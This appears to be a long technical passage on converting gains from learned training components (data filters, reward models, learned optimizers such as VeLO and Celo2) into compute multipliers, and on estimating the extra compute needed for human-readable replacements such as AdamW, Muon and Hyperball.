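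Leaving E out is riskier. *Beyond Data Filtering* fits a curve with no irreducible loss to four models of 34 to 254 million weights. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) also mostly left E out, because its data could not determine it, and reports that this did not change its estimates of the pace of progress. Omitting E does little harm within the range of the runs, where the fit still has roughly the right slope. Far beyond that range, a curve with no floor keeps falling too fast and underestimates the compute needed for a given drop in loss. With E set to zero and the curve matched again at 10^17 FLOP, the 1.32 becomes 1.19. The exponent also falls to about 0.05, so exponents from fits with and without E aren't comparable.

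Estimates based on old published results are much less certain than those from controlled runs. Ho and colleagues fitted a model to over 200 such results and estimated that the transformer lowers the removable loss by 4.6%, with an interval of 3 to 7%. That reduction converts to a compute multiplier of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

### Shortcuts and when they mislead

Few experimenters carry out the full procedure for every component. The simplest shortcut is to count how many steps the new method takes to reach the baseline's final loss. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) did this for the learned data filter in *DataRater*. They trained two models with a billion weights each, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text, and recorded when the second matched the final performance of the first.

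Counting steps requires only two runs and no fitted curve, but it compares a finished run with an unfinished one. The run with the new method usually reaches the baseline's final loss before its own learning rate has fallen. A run planned to stop at that point would have reached a lower loss, so the count tends to understate the gain. Because the loss changes slowly late in training, a little noise can also move the crossing point by many steps. Counting steps also assumes that each step uses the same compute in both runs, which is false if the new optimizer does extra arithmetic or the new model is larger.

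*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) applies the idea in the other direction. It fits a curve to the baseline's loss at each step of training, then finds the step at which the baseline reached the variant's final loss. If the learning rate falls during the baseline run, the error also reverses. This method then overstates the variant's equivalent compute, because a shorter baseline run planned to end at that loss would have needed fewer steps. The reported intervals include variation across the variant's training seeds but not uncertainty in the baseline.

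A better shortcut is the token-equivalent speedup that Wen and colleagues use. For each model size, they trained models with AdamW on several amounts of text and fitted a curve to the final losses. They used the curve to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match a new optimizer's loss, then divided that by the number of tokens the new optimizer had used. Comparing only finished runs matters because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross more than once as the learning rate falls, so the optimizer with the lower loss halfway through may end with the higher one.

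This method holds the model size fixed, which can exaggerate the saving. A small model that has already been trained on a lot of text improves little with more, so AdamW would need many extra tokens to close even a small gap in loss. A developer free to choose the size would train a larger model and close the gap with less compute. Under the Chinchilla formula, for a model of 130 million weights trained on 160 tokens per weight, a 0.02 drop in loss gives a multiplier of 1.15 in tokens but only 1.11 in compute. The two multipliers agree for small drops when the model already has the best size for its compute budget.

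Token counts also omit the compute used per token. Wen and colleagues accept this because good software can keep the overhead of the more complicated optimizers below 10% per step. That is fair for ranking optimizers with large gains, but a 10% overhead would cancel a token speedup of 1.10.

### Charging for the component itself

A learned component uses compute of its own, which belongs in the denominator:

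net multiplier = baseline compute / (training + scoring + meta-training / n)

All terms refer to runs that reach the same performance. Training is the compute used to train the main model, including any extra work the component adds to each step. Scoring is the compute used to run the component, for example to rate documents. Meta-training is the compute used to create the component, and n is the number of training runs that share it.

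Scoring can take more compute than a filter's size suggests because the filter also has to process the text it discards. The filter that Calian and colleagues trained has 50 million weights, and on their least clean dataset it discarded 75% of the text, so it scored about four tokens for each one it kept. Running a network without training it takes about two FLOP per weight per token, so scoring takes about 0.4 billion FLOP per kept token. Training a model with a billion weights on that token takes 6 billion FLOP, so scoring adds nearly 7%. For a model with 32 billion weights, it would add about 0.2%.

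Meta-training is harder to account for because it depends on n. Meta-training the filter took 58.4% of the compute needed to train one model with a billion weights. In the best case Calian and colleagues report, the filter saved 46.6% of the training compute after counting the compute used for scoring. If the baseline run uses 100 units of compute, training and scoring together then use 53.4 and meta-training uses 58.4.

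| Runs that share the filter | Total compute per run | Net multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111.8 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 82.6 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 59.2 | 1.69 |
| Very many | 53.4 | 1.87 |

A developer who used this filter for a single run of that size would use more compute to create it than it saved. Calian and colleagues argue that this compute can be spread over many models, some of them much larger. This is convincing for a big developer, because the meta-training takes only about 7 × 10^19 FLOP if the billion-weight model saw the usual 20 tokens per weight. That is less than 0.01% of the compute for a run the size of Olmo 3's. But the argument assumes that a filter tested on models of up to a billion weights still works for much larger ones. The team also trained a separate filter for each of its three datasets, and a developer who needed a new filter for every new dataset could spread the compute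 over only a few models.

The comparison should include the compute used to create the readable replacement as well as the learned component. Written rules take almost no compute to run, but if a program search found them, that search is their equivalent of meta-training. For example, the compute spent on the search that found the Lion optimizer should be divided by the number of runs that use Lion, and each run's total should include its share. Counting creation compute only for the learned component would make the estimated extra compute for readability too low.

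### Why one corpus cannot rank two data filters

The conversion works well for comparing optimizers because both models are trained on the same text and evaluated on the same test text. A data filter changes the training text, so the choice of test text can determine the result.

Testing each model on text that its own filter kept is the worst option. Repetitive boilerplate is easy to predict, so a filter that kept only boilerplate would produce a very low loss and a useless model. Testing both models on one shared corpus avoids this problem but favours whichever filter keeps text more like that corpus. If one filter keeps encyclopedia articles and the other keeps forum posts, the first model will probably have the lower loss on Wikipedia and the second on a collection of online discussions. Each filter could then have a multiplier above 1 on one corpus and below 1 on the other, and neither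 figure would show which filter produces the better general model.

A shared E is also hard to defend in this case. Two optimizers trained on the same text should approach the same loss floor, but a model that has seen only encyclopedia articles may never predict forum posts as well as one trained on them, however much compute it gets. Its curve on that test would level off at a higher loss. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data selection, partly because loss depends on the dataset. Ho and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement in their historical data came from cleaner text and how much from algorithms that learn more from each token.

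This difficulty affects a growing share of the gains. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes filters that developers train directly to predict which text will improve a model's performance. Such a filter learns whatever its target rewards. Calian and colleagues trained theirs to speed up learning on held-out text from the same unfiltered source, so measuring validation loss on that source comes close to testing the filter on its own objective. They also measured loss on Wikipedia and accuracy on five benchmarks, which is stronger evidence.

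Using several test corpora reduces the problem, provided that each has its own curve. *Beyond Data Filtering* fits separate scaling laws to three evaluation sets for this reason. If a filter has similar multipliers on very different kinds of text, the result is probably sound. If the multipliers disagree, averaging them would hide that the filter improved one ability and weakened another. Benchmark scores are then a better guide, though they are harder to convert.

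### When no multiplier exists

A multiplier exists only if both methods can reach the same performance. The formula fails when the drop d is at least L − E, because the new method's loss is then at or below E, a floor the baseline can't reach with any finite amount of compute. It also fails when the new method never matches the baseline. This happened on some tests with Calian and colleagues' cleanest dataset, and they left the multiplier undefined for those tests.

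Results become unreliable well before that point. On the worked example's curve at 10^22 FLOP, a drop of 0.4 would give a multiplier of about 2,400, and a slightly different E would change that figure enormously. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) shows a similar effect in image recognition. It estimates that new methods halve the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy every 7.7 months, and the compute needed to reach 88% every 0.67 months. The second time is so much shorter because early models might need almost unlimited compute to match the best recent ones.

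A readable pipeline could run into the same limit. If training with a set of written rules levels off at a loss that a learned filter can beat, the component tax is finite above that loss and infinite below it. An estimate should then give the tax at the lowest loss that both versions reached in actual runs, and note separately that the learned version reached a lower one.

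## Converting benchmark and reinforcement-learning gains

Pretraining loss can't measure the effect of a component that acts after pretraining. A reward model, for example, changes how well the finished model answers questions, so its benefit appears only in benchmark scores or people's preferences. A data filter that improves mathematics but weakens general knowledge might also leave the average loss unchanged. For such components, the estimate has to start from a benchmark score and convert it to compute.

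### Matching an improvement with extra pretraining

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) set out a method for converting benchmark gains into equivalent pretraining compute. They studied techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. For each technique, they estimated how much more pretraining compute would have raised the model's benchmark score by the same amount. They call this compute multiplier, which is based on scores instead of loss, the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues later extended it into the function f(C).

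Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a small model using a technique beat a larger model without it, then took the ratio of the models' training compute as a lower limit on the multiplier. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that can call a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the multiplier on those tests was at least about 20. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant gain even though it could call a translation system.

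Most of the techniques the team surveyed had multipliers above 5 on some benchmark, and some were above 20. The extra training typically took less than 1% of the original compute. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe models from the GPT-3 era. When the team used newer models to repeat its estimate for prompts that tell a model to reason step by step, the gains were smaller.

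The figures are also coarse, because several of the published multipliers, including 9, 26 and 67, are ratios between the sizes of existing models. Google had trained PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, for example, so an improved 62-billion model was compared with the one about 9 times its size. The multipliers are also less reliable as lower limits than they look. The method assumes that the larger model made the best use of its compute, but GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight, far below the usual 20. A better-planned run could have reached the same score with less compute, which would reduce the multiplier.

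A readability rule for training pipelines wouldn't affect most of these techniques, since they change the prompt or give the finished model tools. InstructGPT is more relevant because OpenAI trained it on human-written examples and then against a reward model. Davidson and colleagues put its multiplier above 3,900 for following instructions and above 130 on some other language tests, but found no gain on many more. The 3,900 figure overstates the loss from removing the reward model, because it includes the benefit of the human-written examples, which a readable pipeline could keep.

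### Reading compute off a benchmark curve

With several baseline models, an experimenter can fit a curve instead of relying on one larger model. Accuracy can't fall far below random guessing or rise above 100%, so the usual choice is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a floor and a ceiling. First rescale each score to the share of the available range:

p = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Then, with s for the steepness of the curve per tenfold increase in compute, the multiplier is

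m = 10^((logit(p_new) − logit(p_old)) / s)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) is a good worked example because the researchers trained the baseline models themselves. They tested five models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with and without retrieval, which lets a model look up passages from its own training data while answering. Their curve has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 94% and a steepness of 0.797. Retrieval raised the largest model's score from 76.3% to 81.9%, so p rose from 0.743 to 0.823 and the compute multiplier is about 4.0.

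The team reports 2.9 for this model. It used the curve to convert only the score with retrieval into compute, then divided by the compute the model actually used. This method understates the gain from retrieval because the model scored slightly below the curve without it. The last column below uses the curve for both scores.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reported multiplier | Both scores read off the curve |
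|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10^21 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 1.9 × 10^22 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 7.0 × 10^22 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 7.3 × 10^23 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

The reported multipliers rise and then fall steeply, while the recalculated ones level off at about 4. The recalculated figures are probably fairer, because the same base model produced both scores and an unlucky training run would have lowered both. The choice of figures strongly affects projections of the gain to a larger model.

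Epoch AI had much less data when it applied this approach to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. It fitted a sigmoid to the training compute and scores of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The multipliers were around 10 across GPQA and two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH level 5 and Mock AIME. Estimated multipliers for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1 to 100.

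Outsiders don't know for certain which base model each reasoning model came from, so Epoch AI had to guess the pairs. For instance, it treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Newer GPT models also had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve overstates the effect of compute alone, which makes the multiplier for reasoning too small.

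The estimate of 10 also excludes the extra compute needed to run the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens per answer as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Training probably accounts for less than half, since the model wrote longer answers even with extended thinking turned off.

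### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one capability index, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that each model has one capability number and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

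Here σ is a sigmoid from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fit finds all the numbers at once, and models that took several benchmarks link the easy tests to the hard ones. A second equation relates capability to training compute F:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

The constant k is the return on extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the training methods. The key assumption is that better methods raise b and leave k alone. Two models trained with equal compute then differ only in b, and the multiplier between them is

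m = exp((capability_new − capability_old) / k)

The team estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168. GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 on the index, and o1 at its high setting has 2.28. If both used the same training compute, the average k gives a multiplier of about 21. The highest k gives 13 and the lowest gives 70. Epoch AI's figure for the same pair on GPQA was about 9.

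The assumption about k is strong, because a method that works better at larger scales would raise k, and its multiplier would grow with compute. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to test this. They also left distilled models out of the compute analysis, because a student model benefits from compute spent on its teacher. The index is therefore poorly suited to measuring what a teacher model adds.

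The index is too coarse for small components. With the average k, a component tax of 1.2 corresponds to a difference of 0.03 on the index, while GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o differ by 0.11. The index is more useful for checking a large claimed gain, such as the one from reasoning training, against a broad set of tests.

### Where the conversion fails

When a benchmark is saturated, a small gain in score can look like a very large compute multiplier. On the MMLU curve above, going from 60% to 61% is equivalent to using 1.18 times the compute, while going from 92% to 93% is equivalent to using 7 times. Near the ceiling, a few faulty or leaked questions could account for the whole multiplier. Scores close to random guessing have the same problem, so the comparison is usable only if both methods score near the middle of the curve.

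Converting a gain on one task into pretraining compute causes a different error, because extra pretraining improves a model at most things, while many components help with only a few. In the retrieval experiments, the largest model's multiplier was 1.6 for humanities questions and 3.5 for science and mathematics. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks it checked. If a readable pipeline needed ten times the pretraining to match a learned one at competition mathematics, the resulting model would probably be far better at everything else, so a factor of 10 would overstate the compute needed for an equally useful model.

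Some techniques shift compute from training to inference, the computation used to answer questions. Suppose a developer uses one unit of compute for training and one for answering users. A technique with a training multiplier of 10 improves the model as much as ten times the training compute would, but it also makes answers ten times longer. It raises the developer's total from 2 units to 11. Training with ten times the compute would also raise the total to 11, or somewhat more if the model got larger and needed more compute per token, so the technique saves this developer almost nothing overall. When estimating a component tax, the simplest remedy is to give both models the same number of tokens per answer. If that isn't possible, the estimate should report the extra inference compute alongside the tax as a separate figure.

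Finally, some abilities may be out of reach of any feasible amount of pretraining. Davidson and colleagues gave no multiplier for programs that let a language model carry out chemical experiments, because the model can't do the task at all without them. Epoch AI points out that a very large multiplier can imply a training run that needs more text than exists. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) tested a learned component, a second network called a critic, whose feedback improved a trading model. Continuing the original pretraining with matched compute reproduced none of the gain, though far more pretraining might still have helped.

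### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

Reinforcement-learning experiments need their own curve, because the developer can also spend more on this stage alone. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how success rates rise with reinforcement-learning compute. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They tested it on 1,000 problems held out of training and fitted

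R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The equation holds for one base model and one set of training problems.

A change in C_mid alone gives an ordinary multiplier. If a better method halves C_mid, it reaches every success rate with half the compute. A change in A, the fitted ceiling, may not give a multiplier at all. In one experiment, the team raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision. Since the old method approaches 0.52 but never passes it, no finite amount of reinforcement-learning compute would take it to 0.55.

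Below the old ceiling, a multiplier exists but depends on where the experimenter measures it. If the two curves differ only in their ceilings, it is

m = ((A_new − R) / (A_old − R))^(1/B)

With the two measured ceilings and an illustrative B of 2, this gives:

| Success rate to match | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 2.3 |
| 0.515 | 4.4 |
| 0.519 | 9.5 |
| 0.52 or more | None |

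A developer could thus report almost any multiplier for the same change by choosing the target success rate. The multiplier is also sensitive to error in the ceiling, A. Khatri and colleagues put that error at about 0.02, based on three repeated runs. If the old ceiling were 0.54, the multiplier at a success rate of 0.50 would be 1.7, but if it were 0.50 there would be no multiplier, because the old method would never reach that rate. A report should therefore give both ceilings and a multiplier at a success rate well below the lower one.

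The higher precision is implemented in ordinary code, so it adds nothing to the legibility tax. But a learned reward model could also raise the ceiling if its readable replacement rewarded the wrong answers, and more training with that replacement wouldn't fix the problem.

Estimating a ceiling takes long runs. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run and predicted the second half well. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used much shorter runs and compared the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. When training continued to almost twice the compute, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. A short experiment therefore can't show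 whether a readable reward rule lowers the ceiling or only slows learning.

More pretraining may also raise the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess and found that lower pretraining loss predicted a higher success rate after reinforcement learning. A model with 1 billion weights showed the same pattern in mathematics. So a readable pipeline that plateaus below its target might still reach it with a better base model. The tax would then be finite in total training compute, even though it is infinite in reinforcement-learning compute.

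How much pretraining compute a reinforcement-learning gain is worth depends on how success is measured. Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning consistently helped when their models had one attempt per puzzle. When one correct answer in 16 attempts was enough, the larger models barely improved, and extra pretraining was often a better use of compute. On several mathematics tests, Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the success rate for one attempt but lowered it for 1,024.

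A multiplier for reinforcement learning also applies to only part of the training compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to figures that Khatri and colleagues cite. If a readable reward rule doubled the reinforcement-learning compute, the total would rise by 3.6%. If the two stages used equal compute, the same doubling would raise the total by 50%. Reinforcement learning's share has been growing. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1, so an estimate based on an older model's share would understate the added compute for a current model.

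### Choosing a yardstick

The right yardstick depends on what the component changes:

- **The training procedure, with the text unchanged:** use pretraining loss, which is the most precise measure. Optimizers belong here.
- **The training text:** use several benchmarks on which both models score in the middle of the range, and fit a separate curve to each. Add the capability index only if the expected gain is large.
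- **The reward signal:** use success on held-out tasks as a function of reinforcement-learning compute. Report the ceilings, then convert any multiplier into a change in total training compute. Neither version's own reward signal should decide what counts as success.

Both models should go through the same post-training before they are benchmarked. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that larger base models often score below smaller ones, while the best scores after post-training rise much more consistently with pretraining compute. A curve fitted to base-model scores could therefore produce a meaningless multiplier.

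If two suitable measures disagree by more than their margins of error, the estimate should give both. For example, if replacing a learned filter has a component tax of 1.1 on general knowledge and 1.6 on mathematics, the developer should calculate and label a separate total for each, because the average of 1.35 would be wrong for both. If one ability has no finite multiplier, its entry should give the tax at a score that both versions can comfortably reach, as with loss.

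## Optimizers and what a learned update rule adds

An optimizer turns each gradient into a change in the model's weights. Researchers have worked for years on hand-written optimizers, so a learned optimizer already has a strong human-readable replacement.

AdamW, the usual choice for language models, changes each weight w as follows:

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the step size similar for weights with large gradients and weights with small ones. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and λ sets how much.

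AdamW treats each weight separately, although most of a network's weights sit in large matrices. Muon, a newer formula, works on a whole matrix at once. Any matrix of updates is a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength. Muon sets all the strengths to roughly 1, so that weak directions also get a full-sized step. It does this by applying one line of algebra five times to M, the matrix of averaged gradients:

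M ← aM + bM(MᵀM) + cM(MᵀM)²

where a, b and c are fixed numbers. Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train its Kimi K2 model. A person can follow every step of both formulas, so any readability rule would allow them.

### Hand-written optimizers under fair tuning

Inventors of new optimizers have typically claimed that their methods train language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. Wen and colleagues tested ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights, tuning each optimizer separately. They trained on 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla amount of text (about 20 tokens per weight). The largest speedup was 1.4 times, for the smallest model. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon and the other leading methods were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

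Most of the difference comes from poorly tuned baselines. Several earlier comparisons copied AdamW's learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe. When Wen and colleagues changed only that setting on a 100-million-parameter model, AdamW became almost twice as fast.

Giving both optimizers the same settings doesn't solve this problem. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, the formula found by program search, and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would put at least one of them at a disadvantage. Results are also sensitive to the learning rate. For a model with 520 million weights, doubling the Soap optimizer's learning rate from its best value eliminated its advantage over a weaker optimizer.

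*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) shows how large a gap can appear when optimizers share settings. AdamW and Muon both used a peak learning rate of 0.002. With the Chinchilla amount of text, AdamW reached a loss of 2.943 and Muon 2.895. With eight times as much text, AdamW reached 2.801. Interpolating between the two AdamW runs suggests that AdamW would need nearly twice the text to match Muon, compared with 1.4 times in the tuned benchmark. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW did best at a learning rate of 0.008, four times as high, on a model of 130 million weights, though the best rate varies with model and batch size.

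Comparing unfinished runs can also inflate a gain, because some settings make the loss fall quickly at first and then level off.

The results from Wen and colleagues don't settle how good Muon is. The multiplier of 1.55 quoted for Muon in the section on converting losses is higher than any in their results, while a benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked two variants of AdamW above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this ranking is mostly because Semenov's team used much smaller batches, which favour methods that average out noise. The best readable optimizer therefore depends partly on the hardware, which determines what batch sizes are practical.

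### Whether the gains vanish in larger models

The decline from 1.4 to 1.1 suggested that better optimizers might not help large models at all. Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. In their longest runs at 1.2 billion weights, on 193 billion tokens, AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks and Muon 67.0%. However, for a given model size, the speedups of the best methods grew with the amount of text.

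In a sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) trace some of the decline to weight decay. Modern networks rescale the numbers that pass between layers, so doubling every entry in a weight matrix often leaves the output almost unchanged. The output depends mainly on the matrix's direction, meaning the proportions between its entries. An update of a given size turns a large matrix less than a small one. Weight decay keeps the matrices from growing, so it indirectly controls how fast they turn.

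The team's method, Hyperball, controls the turning directly:

W ← R × N(W − η × R × N(u))

W is the weight matrix, u is the update from an ordinary optimizer such as Muon, and N divides a matrix by its size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). R is the size of W at the start of training. Every step therefore has a fixed length relative to the matrix, and the matrix returns to its original size after each step. This adds one line of algebra to a readable optimizer.

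At 1.2 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, while Muon with weight decay was about 1.1 times as fast. The advantage grew with longer runs. At 130 million weights, Hyperball also gave Muon a lower loss at every amount of text from 1 to 128 billion tokens.

In the largest test, which trained models of 8 billion weights on 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. On the curve from the earlier worked example, a drop of 0.04 at that scale is equivalent to using about 1.7 times the compute. That figure is too unreliable to use because the team chose the settings of both runs by hand. Retuning AdamW lowered its loss by nearly as much in the first benchmark, so poor settings alone could explain most of the gap.

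These results undermine the general claim that optimizer gains disappear as models grow, because some of the loss came from a fault that one line of algebra corrects. They don't show that the gains stay constant, since the team measured the speedup of 1.2 to 1.3 at only one model size, and the 8-billion-weight comparison is too loosely controlled to extend the trend.

Hyperball doesn't help everywhere, either. In a public contest to train a small model in as few steps as possible, Muon took 3,325 steps with or without it, though the loss was slightly lower with it. Hyperball reduced AdamW's steps from 5,625 to 4,875.

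A lower pretraining loss may also not produce a better finished model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares the two optimizers on models of 60 million weights that were then fine-tuned on mathematics questions. Muon always had the lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining text, the AdamW models offered a better trade-off between learning the mathematics and retaining what they had learned earlier. Larger models reached that point with less text. If this holds at full scale, part of Muon's measured saving would disappear in post-training, which would weaken both the readable baseline and any learned optimizer that borrows from Muon.

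The best readable optimizer currently has a multiplier of about 1.2 to 1.3 over tuned AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, and that number will probably rise. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) describes two more hand-designed variants that beat both Muon and AdamW on models of 210 and 720 million weights, even though they mostly used settings tuned for Muon.

### How a small network becomes an optimizer

A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a network that is tiny compared with the model it trains. One standard design, small_fc, appears in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* by Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026). For each weight in the model, the network reads 39 numbers. They include the current gradient, the weight's value, running averages of the gradient over three time spans, averages for the weight's row and column in its matrix, and 11 numbers that encode how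 many steps have passed. These go through two layers of 32 units and produce two outputs, a direction d and a magnitude m, which set the step:

step = 0.001 × d × e^(0.001 × m)

The same network handles every weight in the model, so a rule trained on small models can run on large ones.

This network has only about 2,400 weights of its own, yet a reviewer couldn't work out from them how it would behave in a new situation. Its inputs are familiar quantities, many of which AdamW also uses, but the way the network combines them is unreadable.

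Developers find the network's weights through meta-training, which means training the optimizer itself on many small training problems:

1. Pick a small task, such as classifying tiny images, and make two copies of the optimizer with opposite random changes to its weights.
2. Use each copy to train a small model for some number of steps.
3. Compare the losses, and move the optimizer's weights towards the copy that did better.
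4. Repeat, often 100,000 times, on different tasks and starting points.

Random changes are cruder than ordinary gradients, but gradients become very noisy when they have to pass back through thousands of training steps.

The optimizer's arithmetic adds little compute to large runs. The small_fc network takes about 4,700 FLOP per model weight at each step. Training on a batch of 524,000 tokens, the size Huang and colleagues used for their largest language model, takes about 3 million FLOP per weight, so the overhead is about 0.15%. The overhead is 2.4% with the much smaller batches they used for their smallest model. Memory is a bigger problem because small_fc stores four running averages for every weight, twice as many as AdamW.

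### The largest attempt, and an independent check

VeLO (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) took more compute to train than any other learned optimizer to date. Its meta-training used about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip) and covered a wide variety of small tasks. A larger network processes each weight matrix as a whole and generates the tiny network that updates the matrix's individual weights. VeLO sets its own step sizes, so in principle the user has nothing to tune.

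On a test set of 83 small tasks, VeLO was faster than Adam on every one, and more than 4 times faster on about half. The team tried 15 learning rates for Adam on each task. On more than 85% of the tasks, VeLO also beat a strong baseline, a relative of AdamW for which the team tested 1,000 combinations of settings. But every task could finish on one chip in under an hour, and the tasks resembled those used for meta-training.

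The advantage did not carry over to large language models. With a model of 100 million weights, many runs diverged until the team added weight decay. VeLO then beat Adafactor, a relative of Adam, with small batches but lost to it with very large ones. With 8 billion weights, VeLO did worse at each step than an untuned Adafactor, even though VeLO's batches contained four times as much text. Taken literally, this result implies a compute multiplier below 0.25, though batches that large may have been inefficient. Across several kinds of model, VeLO fell behind when the model had more than about 500 million weights.

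In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO on four tasks from a standard benchmark, covering advertising, medical scans, photographs and molecules, but not language. They left the baselines at their default settings, which should have favoured VeLO. Even so, Adam reached the target training loss or accuracy within the time limit on all four tasks, while VeLO did so on only one. VeLO did better on held-out data, reaching the target on three tasks to Adam's one. Rezk and colleagues suspect that this is partly because VeLO fitted the training data less closely, which helps when a model is memorizing its examples. That benefit is less relevant to language models, which usually see most of their text only once.

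Compared with the simple optimizers that Rezk and colleagues used to set the time limits, VeLO took about 39% longer per step on the advertising task and 18% longer on photographs, but hardly any longer on the other two tasks. It also still needed tuning, because the user has to specify how many steps the run will last, and changing that number by a quarter determined whether VeLO reached some of the targets.

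Even if VeLO had worked well, the compute spent on meta-training would have been hard to recover. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) estimates that meta-training used about ten times the training compute of GPT-3. By the six-FLOP rule, that is roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or three times the pretraining compute of the larger Olmo 3 model. A learned optimizer with a multiplier of 1.2 would save a sixth of the compute in a pretraining run the size of Olmo 3's, so a developer would need about 18 such runs to recover the compute used for meta-training.

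### Learned rules that take hours to train

Researchers have since tried to get the same generality from far less meta-training. muLO scales updates to suit the network's width, so that a rule trained on narrow networks transfers to wide ones. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) trained an update rule, then froze it and trained a second network to set the step size, which took 24 GPU-hours in total. They report that Celo beat VeLO and 15 tuned hand-designed optimizers on a range of unfamiliar tasks. But in the later *Celo2* paper, Moudgil and two of the same colleagues concede that Celo fails on large tasks and that both Celo and muLO fall somewhat short of VeLO.

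Celo2 leaves the step size to the user and learns only the update. It also rescales the network's output to a standard size before using it. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on four sets of images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The resulting rule trained a language model of 1.3 billion weights without instability and beat both AdamW and VeLO. Moudgil and colleagues describe it as "competitive" with Muon.

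One reason not to credit the learned network with all of this gain is that Celo2 also uses Muon's step for evening out the directions of an update, and uses Adam for some of the weights. In the team's own tests, both additions improved on the network alone. A readable pipeline could keep both and would lose only the learned network.

The other reason is tuning. Moudgil and colleagues usually tried seven learning rates for each optimizer, the highest being 0.001. Wen and colleagues found that a rate eight times higher worked best for AdamW on a model of 130 million weights. The two teams used different models and batches, so this doesn't prove that AdamW needed a higher rate than Moudgil and colleagues tried, but it makes that quite possible.

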